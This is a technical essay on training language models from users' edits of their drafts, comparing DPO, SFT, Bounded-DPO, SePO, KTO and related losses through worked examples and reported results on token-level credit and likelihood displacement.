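The case is harder when the edited text is worse than what the model would now write. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of systems that the company had since replaced. A newer model's translations were better overall than the old edits, but the edits still followed the company's style guide more closely. The edits were also still better than their drafts, so the preference for edit over draft was sound, but the edited text was no longer a sensible target.

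Researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 old corrections of English-to-Hindi translations, filtered for improvements in style and punctuation. They then measured the share of new translations that passed all seven of their quality checks, as judged by another language model. SFT raised this share by 1.8 percentage points and made the translations considerably more fluent, but less faithful to the required terminology. DPO lowered the share by 0.4 points, which is within the noise.

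Their own loss raised it by 14.9 points. This loss tends to make both the old draft and its correction less likely, but lowers the draft's probability more. It also adds a penalty if the model's own earlier translation becomes less likely, and limits how far the model's probabilities can shift at each token. Without the per-token limit, the gain was 7.4 points.

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on the automatic judge. On unfiltered Turkish data the gain was only 4.6 points, which suggests much of the benefit in Hindi came from choosing edits that were better in a known way. Accuracy in Hindi fell by 5.4 points according to the automatic judge and 3.5 according to the translators.

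## Does the learned value function single out the corrected words?

When a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", the value view requires the credit to go to the day, not the rest of the sentence. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues shows that such word-level credit is possible, but not that training produces it.

### Only the totals enter the loss

As the earlier worked example showed, the DPO loss depends on the total margin, not on how the words share it. In the extreme case, a model could reach the same margin by leaving both days at their reference probabilities and only making "at 3 pm" more likely after "Thursday" and less likely after "Tuesday". It would have the same loss but still write "Tuesday" three times in five.

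More corrections of the same kind wouldn't rule out a model that credits the words after the correction. When only the day changes, "at 3 pm" follows the right day in the edited text and the wrong day in the draft, so crediting the later words fits every such pair. Whether the network credits the day or the later words depends on which solution it learns more easily.

There is some reason to expect the value function to single out the day. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive how one training step on a preference pair changes the implicit reward of other text, assuming that training adjusts only the model's final layer. A change made in one context carries over to another in proportion to how similarly the network represents the two. At the day, both texts have the same context, so raising "Thursday" and lowering "Tuesday"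 both widen the gap between them. At the next word, "at", the contexts differ only in the day. If their similarity were 0.9, where 1 means identical, lowering "at" in the draft would cancel about nine-tenths of the effect of raising it in the edited text. The later words would then change slowly, and most of the credit would go to the day.

That reasoning covers a one-word change. When a user rewrites a paragraph, the two texts soon have little context in common, and the model can only learn which changes mattered by generalising across many pairs. Suppose users who correct a date usually also delete "I hope this finds you well". The greeting and the wrong date then usually appear together in the rejected drafts, and the loss can't separate their effects until the log contains enough drafts with only one of them.

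### A false salary and a wider search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for word-level credit in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had trained with DPO on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer asked whether to negotiate a job offer. The correct summary gave the writer's expected salary as 38k to 45k and the offer as 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers edited the summary to change the offer to 250k and the position to management, then computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions.

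The rewards for the false salary and job title stood out, while those for the other words stayed much the same. The model picked out the false job title even though it came after the false salary, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign that it can combine what it learned from different training examples. The result is more impressive because the training pairs were whole summaries that could differ in every word, so they showed much less about which words were at fault than a correction pair would.

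Still, Rafailov and colleagues call this illustration qualitative. They show a few examples and don't count how often the model misses an error or flags a correct word. A log of edits would allow a stricter test, in which a model is trained on some correction pairs and then checked on new drafts to see whether its lowest-scoring words are the ones users changed. Neither their paper nor the later work described below includes that test.

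Their second experiment used the implicit rewards to guide the writing of summaries. If the rewards for a partial text are informative, they should help to identify a good summary before it is finished. According to the derivation, searching for the highest reward, including the expected value of what comes next, is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under an ideally trained model. The researchers therefore used beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.

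Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 256 held-out posts, using GPT-4 to compare each summary with the one people had preferred. Keeping five partial texts during the search instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the win rate fell, even though the summaries became far longer and GPT-4 tends to favour length. They interpreted this as over-optimisation, in which the search finds text that scores well on the learned reward without being good.

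The gain is weak evidence that credit is assigned to the right words. Beam search can also improve text from models with no preference training, and this comparison covered only DPO-trained models. The decline is perhaps more informative for anyone hoping to use implicit rewards as values, since it suggests that they become unreliable when a search optimizes them heavily.

### Choosing which words to train on

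Yang and colleagues put the token scores to practical use in a method called selective preference optimisation, or SePO. It works in four steps:

1. Train a small model with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on the preference pairs.
2. Score every token in the dataset by the log of its probability under the DPO-trained model divided by its probability under the SFT model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred answer and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one.
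4. Train a larger model to raise the average log-probability of the first group relative to the second.

On the meeting example, a good scorer would keep "Thursday" and "Tuesday" and drop most of the rest.

The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4's answers on Arena-Hard. The scorers had about one billion parameters. SimPO is the closest comparison because it also averages over length and needs no reference model, but it trains on every token.

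| Model trained | Before | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.0 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 15.5 |

SePO scored highest every time, but it usually beat the better of the other two methods by less than a point. With 500 questions, a gap that small could easily be chance for any one model. Its consistent lead across five models is stronger evidence than any single gap.

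Experiments with worse scorers provide better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. On AlpacaEval, TinyLlama fell below its starting score when the scorer had seen less than 40% of the preference data. For the larger Llama models, the thresholds were 50% and 70%. Pythia 6.9B scored 9 points higher with tokens chosen by a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer than with those chosen by a 70-million-parameter one. The smaller scorer gave most tokens similar scores.

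So a DPO-trained model can learn which tokens are useful, but it needs a lot of data first. Forty percent of the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs is roughly 24,000 pairs, far more than one person's edits would supply. *Se-DPO* found that the highest-reward tokens change during training, which also suggests that the model needs a lot of data.

Most of the benefit came from a minority of tokens. As Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens they trained on from 10% to 50%, Llama 2 7B's AlpacaEval score rose from 8.4% to 14.8%, then levelled off. Selection helped more when the data was poor. On an older dataset with weaker answers, DPO lowered the 13B model's Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO, which trains only on the selected tokens, raised it from 12.0% to 13.6%.

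SePO did less well in mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning. None of these results show that the selected words are the ones a person would have changed. A high score means that DPO made a token much more likely. This can happen because readers cared about the token or because it tends to appear alongside something they cared about.

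### Does it help to mark the edit?

A developer could also give the changed words extra weight instead of relying on training to single them out. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *RLHF-V* with a model that answers questions about images. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments, those that didn't match the image, in its answers to 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each.

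Yu and colleagues argue that corrections make credit assignment easier. The difference between two independent answers mixes the quality people care about with shallow habits, such as a fondness for certain words, and with random variation in phrasing. A correction removes most of the last two. Their version of DPO then replaces the log-probability of each answer with a weighted average:

(1/N) [ Σ over unchanged tokens log p + γ Σ over corrected tokens log p ]

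Here p is a token's probability given the tokens before it, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. They set γ to 5. In "The meeting is on Thursday at 3 pm", one of the eight words, "Thursday", is corrected, so its share of the weight would rise from 1/8 to 5/12.

People then checked each model's answers to 146 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of hallucination, so lower is better.

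| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Extra question-answering data | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| The same, plus corrections with extra weight | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The corrections reduced the share of answers with false objects by about a third, but the extra weight made little difference. The gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers, and the weighted version did better on positions but worse on numbers. The weighted version also divides by length, which ordinary DPO doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

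The corrections seem to have helped more than their weights. With 200 of them, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked answers. The weights may have added little because a correction pair already concentrates training on the changed words, as the pushes on the shared words largely cancel. But explicit weights also added little in the 2D-DPO experiments by Li and colleagues, which didn't use edits. When they weighted each sentence only by GPT-4's rating of its helpfulness, Arena-Hard scores were 29.8% against 29.4% for ordinary DPO with one model, and 26.7% against 25.9% with another. Both differences are within the margin of error.

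Local credit made a larger difference in *Beyond Saying Less*, where Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of stored pairs. Their model described images, and labels for 160 kinds of object showed which of its claims were true. When they penalised a whole description for its false objects, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell to 4%. But the model achieved this mainly by mentioning fewer objects, because one false claim also counted against every true claim in the same description. Rewarding whole descriptions for both accuracy and coverage had the opposite problem, and the share of false mentions rose to 17%.

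Long and colleagues then gave each clause-sized piece of text its own reward. By their labels, false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage, the share of objects present that the model mentioned, rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. When they used an even smaller unit and rewarded each object name separately, training became unstable and false mentions increased along with coverage, which they attribute to breaking up units of meaning.

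For edits, this suggests crediting a phrase such as "on Thursday" and not just the changed token. The evidence is indirect, because the rewards came from object labels and the model learned from its own new descriptions. A DPO-trained model in the same study avoided the collapse in coverage without any local credit. Its combined score for accuracy and coverage on one set of images rose from 64.2 to 70.0, compared with 78.7 for the clause-level method.

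### Does the credit follow the word or its meaning?

Even if the credit goes to "Thursday", the model may have learned something about that word but little about the day. Comparisons with explicit reward models are relevant here. Such a model starts from the same language model but adds a layer that turns its internal representation of a whole answer into a score. It can learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

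Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on chat and instruction data and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer first. The explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments on new examples from the training dataset and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across the five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

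The gap affected later training too. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label a DPO-trained model's new answers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to specific tokens. Suppose a model learns to prefer "Thursday" to "Tuesday" and then has to rank "Thurs" against "Tues". If training changes only the final layer, DPO raises the score of "Thursday" and lowers that of "Tuesday", but the implicit rewards of the two abbreviations stay equal, so the model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model can rank "Thurs" higher if the network represents it much like "Thursday". Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers.

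Their experiments removed both restrictions by using longer answers and training the whole network. In the simplest experiment, models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so learning the original wordings had taught the implicit models the reverse preference for the paraphrases.

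Results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. The table shows average accuracy (%) across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
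| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Lin and colleagues found no overall gap on familiar data, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points for chat. The implicit reward isn't always worse, since it did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Its weakness is clearest when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar, as is common in edits.

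In a test by Razin and colleagues, an implicit reward model learned to judge answers without learning to write them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The model identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but couldn't write a single one. This result counts against an older explanation, that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

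The gap also remained with explicit models trained on the representations of every partial answer. A developer could therefore train a separate value layer on correction pairs to give a score after each word. That would be closer to PVP, where the Q-function is a separate network from the policy. But the experiments measured only rankings of whole answers, so it's unclear whether such a layer would assign the credit to the corrected word.

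How much this matters depends on the edit. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the answers appeared in training. Corrections to weekdays nearly meet that condition, since the same few names recur in new emails. A user who softens blunt refusals may never use the same words twice, so an implicit reward tied to particular tokens would generalise much less well to new refusals.

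## What happens when the draft and the edit are almost identical?

When a user changes only "Tuesday" to "Thursday", the draft and the edited text differ by one word. Training on such a pair may be risky, because DPO's loss can fall while both texts become less likely.

Suppose training could change the model's choice of day in either of two ways:

| Next word | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
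|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Tuesday | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Any other word | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

In both outcomes, "Thursday" ends up four times as likely as "Tuesday", after starting half as likely. With β at 0.1 and the other words in the sentence unaffected, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.595 in both. But in outcome B the model is less likely to write "Thursday" than it was before training, and three times in four it writes something that appears in neither the draft nor the edit. The SFT loss would have revealed this problem, because it rises from 1.20 to 1.61 in outcome B.

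Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, in which the preferred text becomes less likely during preference training even as it becomes more likely relative to the rejected text. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to an equally good text, such as "Thurs", and catastrophic if it goes to a much worse one, such as "Friday". Several groups have found that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are right and almost any displacement is damaging. Factual corrections are probably similar.

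### How the right word becomes less likely

The loss permits outcome B, but that doesn't explain why training would move toward it. If training could adjust each word's logit separately, DPO would raise the logit for "Thursday" and lower the one for "Tuesday", so the probability of "Thursday" could only go up. Displacement requires the model's internal representation of the text to change as well.

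A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Each word in its vocabulary has a list of the same length, and the model computes the word's logit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To raise Thursday's logit relative to Tuesday's, training moves the hidden state in the direction of Thursday's numbers minus Tuesday's. This also raises the logit of any other word whose numbers point in that direction.

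Here is an invented case with two numbers per word, starting from the reference probabilities above:

| Next word | Word's numbers | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | (4, 0.5) | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| Tuesday | (4, −0.5) | −0.5 | −1.15 |
| Any other word | (0, 8) | +8 | +7.35 |

The 4 that both days share cancels, so the hidden state moves in the direction (0, 1). The last column gives the initial rate of change, which is each word's change in logit minus the probability-weighted average change of 0.65. "Thursday" becomes more likely relative to "Tuesday", but both lose probability to the other word. Training also adjusts the words' own numbers, which always helps "Thursday", so displacement happens only when the effect of the hidden state is larger.

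Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They fine-tuned three models to output agreement or disagreement with a statement, then trained each on one pair with DPO. The table shows the largest fall in each run, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
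| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |

When the two words had similar meanings, probability often shifted to words with the opposite meaning. The shift in the last row was benign because the model only switched to other ways of writing "yes". The drops also occurred with IPO instead of DPO, and in models that had not had the initial fine-tuning.

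In longer texts, the shared words after a correction are another cause. Suppose the model gives "at" a probability of 0.99 after "Thursday" and 0.90 after "Tuesday". In the final layer, the edited text pushes the logit of "at" up with a strength of 0.01, and the draft pushes it down with a strength of 0.10. With the similarity of 0.9 from the earlier example, 0.09 of the draft's push carries over to the edited text. This outweighs the upward push of 0.01, so "at" becomes less likely after "Thursday", even though the user kept "at". Each such effect may be tiny, but a long email with one correction has many shared words after it.

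### A better measure than edit distance

Pal and colleagues had shown earlier in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement in controlled tests. Razin and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity, based on hidden states. Let H′ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the edited text, and H the same sum for the draft. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

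CHES = H′ · H − H′ · H′

where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation that produces a logit. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score simplifies an exact expression that also depends on the model's predictions at each position.

To test it, they sorted ordinary preference data by CHES score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five levels. Training on higher-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Edit distance did not predict this displacement. The edit-distance result is limited evidence about corrections, because the datasets weren't logs of edits, and even their most similar pairs may have differed by more than a word.

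The CHES score also depends on length. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, replacing one token in an eight-token draft would score 8 × 8 − 8² = 0. Cutting twelve tokens to eight would score 8 × 12 − 8² = 32, and expanding eight to twelve would score 12 × 8 − 12² = −48. Real hidden states differ, but they point in broadly similar directions, and Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. Edits that only trim a wordy draft could therefore be particularly risky.

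Other pairs in the log can deepen the decline. "Thursday" is the edited word in one email and may be the rejected word in another. Razin and colleagues show that such contradictions can have this effect, and that even unrelated pairs sometimes contribute. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect between answers with related meanings.

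### Refusal training that backfired

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each chat model wrote two answers to each request, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The chat models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

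After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate.

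Razin and colleagues fixed the problem by filtering the data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

The pairs of two refusals resemble the draft and edit that a log would contain if a user softened a blunt refusal, so the experiment is a warning about stylistic edits. But the filter is poorly suited to edits because it would discard 85% or more of a user's corrections, possibly including the light ones that take the least effort to make.

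### Is some decline to be expected?

Rafailov and colleagues offer a different explanation, which begins with an identity:

average of β log [ π / π_ref ] = −β KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The average is over tokens that the reference model would choose. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so once training changes the model, the average implicit reward of the reference model's own text must be negative.

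The edited text can still become more likely despite this. In outcome A, "Thursday" has risen to 0.72, but the average log-ratio is −0.46 because it includes the fall in "Tuesday". However, developers often use SFT on the preferred texts first and then take that model as the reference. The reference model's own text is then much like the preferred texts, so the average that must fall is the one for the preferred texts. If SFT had already raised "Thursday" to 0.95, its log-probability could rise by only another 0.05, but it could fall much further.

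In experiments with summaries, the implicit rewards of both texts declined when SFT came first. Without SFT, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

The identity explains why probability declines on average after SFT on preferred texts, but not which pairs will be affected or where the probability will go. Similarity between hidden states partly explains both, and it also explains declines that occur without SFT. When the reference model wrote the drafts and hasn't yet trained on the edits, the identity implies only that text like the drafts will become less likely, which is what the developer wants. If the edited texts also become less likely, there must be another cause, and similarity is the most likely one.

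Some decline may also be harmless. Berger and colleagues got their best translations by running SFT on the human edits before preference training, which is the order that should produce a decline.

### Bounding each value or only the gap

Peng and colleagues' PVP avoids this problem in robots by giving each action's value its own target. Once both values are on target, lowering them together increases the loss. The agents drove much worse without this constraint.

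IPO, the method that Berger and colleagues used, bounds only the gap between the texts. With β at about 0.24, its target is a log-odds increase of 2.08, which outcomes A and B both achieve exactly, so the loss is zero for each. This may be why IPO didn't prevent displacement in the one-word experiments. A closer translation of PVP would give each text's implicit reward a target of its own:

L = ( r̂(y′) − c )² + ( r̂(y) + c )²

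The target c would have to be small, because with β at 0.1, "Thursday" can't score above 0.12 even if its probability reaches 1. Researchers have mostly tested other remedies.

The simplest is to add an SFT term with weight α, so that the loss becomes L_DPO + α L_SFT. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, instead adds a penalty when the preferred text falls below its reference probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write its loss as

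L = −log σ( r̂(y′) − r̂(y) − λ max( 0, −r̂(y′) ) )

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the draft's probability under the trained model with a mixture:

L = −log σ( β log [ π(y′) / π_mix(y) ] − β log [ π_ref(y′) / π_ref(y) ] )

π_mix(y) = λ π(y) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y)

Because the mixture never falls below (1 − λ) π_ref(y), there is a limit to how much the model can gain by making the draft unlikely. Applied to the day alone, with β at 0.1, the losses compare as follows:

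| Loss | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| DPO plus SFT, α = 1 | 1.897 | 0.923 | 2.204 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 10 | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.797 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.683 |
| Separate targets, c = 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.042 |

All the alternatives to DPO give outcome A a lower loss than outcome B. Bounded-DPO still gives B a slightly lower loss than no training. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred text keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability. For "Thursday" that minimum is 0.15, so the guarantee would not rule out a probability of 0.20.

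In this example, the SFT term makes B worse than no training only if α is above about 0.24, and DPO-Positive does so only if λ is above about 5.1. A large α has a drawback, because the SFT term stays at full strength while DPO's push weakens. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the SFT term pushes up the probability of the preferred text at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

Cho and colleagues saw these patterns when they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a preference dataset. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The SFT term pushed the probability of the preferred answers toward 1 and moved the model far from its reference, while DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO raised that probability more moderately. But in a toy problem with four possible answers, DPO-Positive sometimes barely changed the probability of the preferred answer, while an answer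 outside the pair became more likely.

The next table shows percentage scores after fuller training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus SFT | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO is ahead throughout, but Cho and colleagues ran each experiment once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance. The experiments do establish that the choice of loss controls whether the probability of the preferred text falls, but it is less certain that preventing the fall makes a better model.

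### Switching losses for difficult pairs

A developer can change the loss only for the pairs most likely to cause trouble. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality, then SFT on the better answer in the remaining, difficult pairs. A pair counts as difficult if its two ratings differ by less than 0.5, as they did for 7,387 pairs in a dataset of about 61,000.

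With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. SFT on the difficult pairs also scored higher on that measure than discarding them. But the Arena-Hard score was 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. When the researchers raised the threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, the AlpacaEval score dropped to 3.8%.

A small change in wording can make a large difference in quality. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" alters one word but turns a useless email into a correct one, so this method would treat it as an easy pair and use DPO. *DCRM* (2025) combines edit distance and the difference in the reference model's probabilities with the difference in reward to measure how much of the difference between two answers is of the kind a developer wants. On that reasoning, the weekday correction is an excellent pair, although its similar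 hidden states make it suspect. Both could be true if the pair identifies the mistake clearly but DPO is a poor way to learn from it.

### Training only on the changed words

If the shared words carry no information about the correction, another option is to leave them out of the loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with SFT. Qwen3-32B had to follow instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese but answering in English. A script or another language model found the first place where Qwen's reasoning broke the instruction and replaced a few words, and Qwen continued from there. This repeated until the whole text complied.

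The loss for each correction is −log π(y* | s), where s is the text up to the mistake and y* is the replacement, which averages less than two tokens. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text between corrections. Training on the replacement can't make it less likely, as DPO can, because the loss doesn't also lower the probability of a rejected text.

The table compares this with SFT on every token of the same corrected texts and with reinforcement learning that scores each answer as a whole. It shows the percentage of answers that followed the instruction. The last column shows accuracy on olympiad mathematics without any such instruction.

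| Training | Familiar instructions | New kinds of instruction | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on every token | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Changed words, fixed data | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Changed words, new data from the current model | 97 | 34 | 59 |

One model reached 40% and the other 87%, although both learned from the same texts. Perhaps the few corrected tokens had little influence when the loss also covered thousands of tokens the model had written itself. Another baseline, SFT-GPT, reached 92% on familiar instructions, but its mathematics score fell to 43%. Collecting new corrections from the current model helped much more with familiar instructions than with new ones.

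These edits are cleaner than a user's would be, because the editor always corrected the first violation of a known rule and the model then wrote a new continuation. A user may change several things for different reasons and leave the rest of the old draft in place.

Yakovleva and colleagues also write out a DPO version but leave testing it to future work. Restricting DPO to the changed words would stop the draft from lowering the probability of the shared words that follow. The corrected word itself could still lose probability, as "No" did to "Yes" in experiments with one-word answers.

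## Can the signal reach text that nobody corrected?

Training only on the changed words uses very little of an edit log, because most words in an edited draft stay as the model wrote them and many drafts go out unchanged. In driving, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) depends on the equivalent data, the stretches where the human didn't intervene. When Peng and colleagues removed the temporal-difference (TD) step that carries value to those stretches, their agents did far worse.

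### Why DPO has no propagation step

PVP's TD step works because it fixes the reward for an unlabelled step at zero. Suppose the best action in the next state has a value of 1 and the agent's current action has a value of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the current action is 0.99, so the error is −0.79 and training raises that action's value. The agent's own driving can therefore reveal errors in the Q-function, and correcting them passes value from later states to earlier ones.

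In the derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues, the reward for a token is whatever makes the Bellman equation hold for the model's logits. Suppose nobody corrected an email that says "Lunch is at noon on Friday". If the model gives "noon" a low Q-value, the equation implies a low reward for "noon", and the Bellman error is still zero. The error is zero for every policy, trained or untrained, so DPO can't learn anything from uncorrected text through this equation.

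DPO can still change text outside its pairs by generalising, so correcting a date in one email may improve the dates in others. PVP's network generalises too, but PVP also uses TD learning, which passes value back from later steps to earlier ones.

### What an untouched draft can teach

DPO also learns nothing from drafts that people leave unchanged, however many there are. The original and edited versions are identical, so their implicit rewards cancel and the margin is exactly zero.

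SFT does learn from drafts the user left alone. Suppose the model drafts the meeting email many times, writing "Thursday" in 30% of drafts, "Tuesday" in 60% and another day in 10%, and the user leaves only the Thursday drafts alone. Averaged over all drafts, SFT on the untouched ones pushes the logit of "Thursday" up by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and that of "Tuesday" down by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the user left every draft alone, the average pushes would cancel. SFT learns from which drafts the user left alone, so the drafts have to vary. In the experiments of Misra and colleagues, the model always chose its most likely token, so it would write the same draft every time for the same prompt. SFT on an untouched draft then only raises the probability of what the model would have written anyway.

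A model that predicts how much editing a draft needs can also learn from drafts that users left unchanged. It can score drafts that no user has seen, so its signal applies to more text than the other two signals in an edit log.

A score for a single draft can also give the Bellman equation some content. Let R be 1 if the user left the draft alone and 0 otherwise. The derivation says that the total reward equals V(s₀) plus the draft's implicit reward, so a developer could train on

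L = ( V(s₀) + r̂(x, y) − R )²

In the earlier example with β at 1, V(s₀) was 0.42. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so an untouched Thursday draft leaves an error of −0.58, and training raises its implicit reward to 0.58. The implicit reward of a corrected Tuesday draft falls to −0.42. These values match the ideal solution, and reaching them doesn't require pairs. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a policy-gradient update with a penalty for leaving the reference model is equivalent to an objective that minimises Bellman errors over whole answers. V(s₀) is hard to estimate from edits. A developer could average over several drafts for the same prompt, but a log normally has only one.

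Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a better-known objective for approvals that don't come in pairs. In its simplest form, the loss is

1 − σ( r̂(x, y) − z ) for an approved text

1 − σ( z − r̂(x, y) ) for a disapproved one

where z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. At the start of training z and r̂ are both zero, and the slope of the logistic function is one quarter. An untouched draft therefore gets a real push upward, where DPO gives it none.

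When the prompt doesn't state the day and the model always guesses "Tuesday", using untouched drafts could also remove DPO's bias against that guess. Suppose one draft in five is left untouched, and a method scores untouched drafts 1 and corrected drafts 0, then subtracts the average of 0.2. The untouched draft pushes "Tuesday" up with a strength of 0.8, and the four corrected drafts each push it down with a strength of 0.2. The pushes cancel, as they should, because "Tuesday" was as good a guess as any other day.

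The cost model predicts only a total, and the other methods apply one score to every word of the draft. All of these methods make it possible to train on untouched drafts, but none of them identifies which words led to the approval.

### Following a rejected word to its end

Developers can't safely test where a robot's rejected action leads, but they can with a language model's. The state after "Tuesday" is known exactly, and the model can generate as many continuations from there as the developer will pay for. Scoring twenty continuations after "Tuesday" and twenty after "Thursday" would give an estimate of both Q-values. If the true value for "Thursday" is 0.9, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.07.

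Sampling continuations at every token takes a lot of computation. For a 200-token email, twenty continuations from each position, averaging 100 tokens, come to 400,000 tokens. An edit reduces this by showing which positions to sample from. Choosing a token determines the next state of the text but not the reward, so someone or something still has to score the continuations, which the user never reads.

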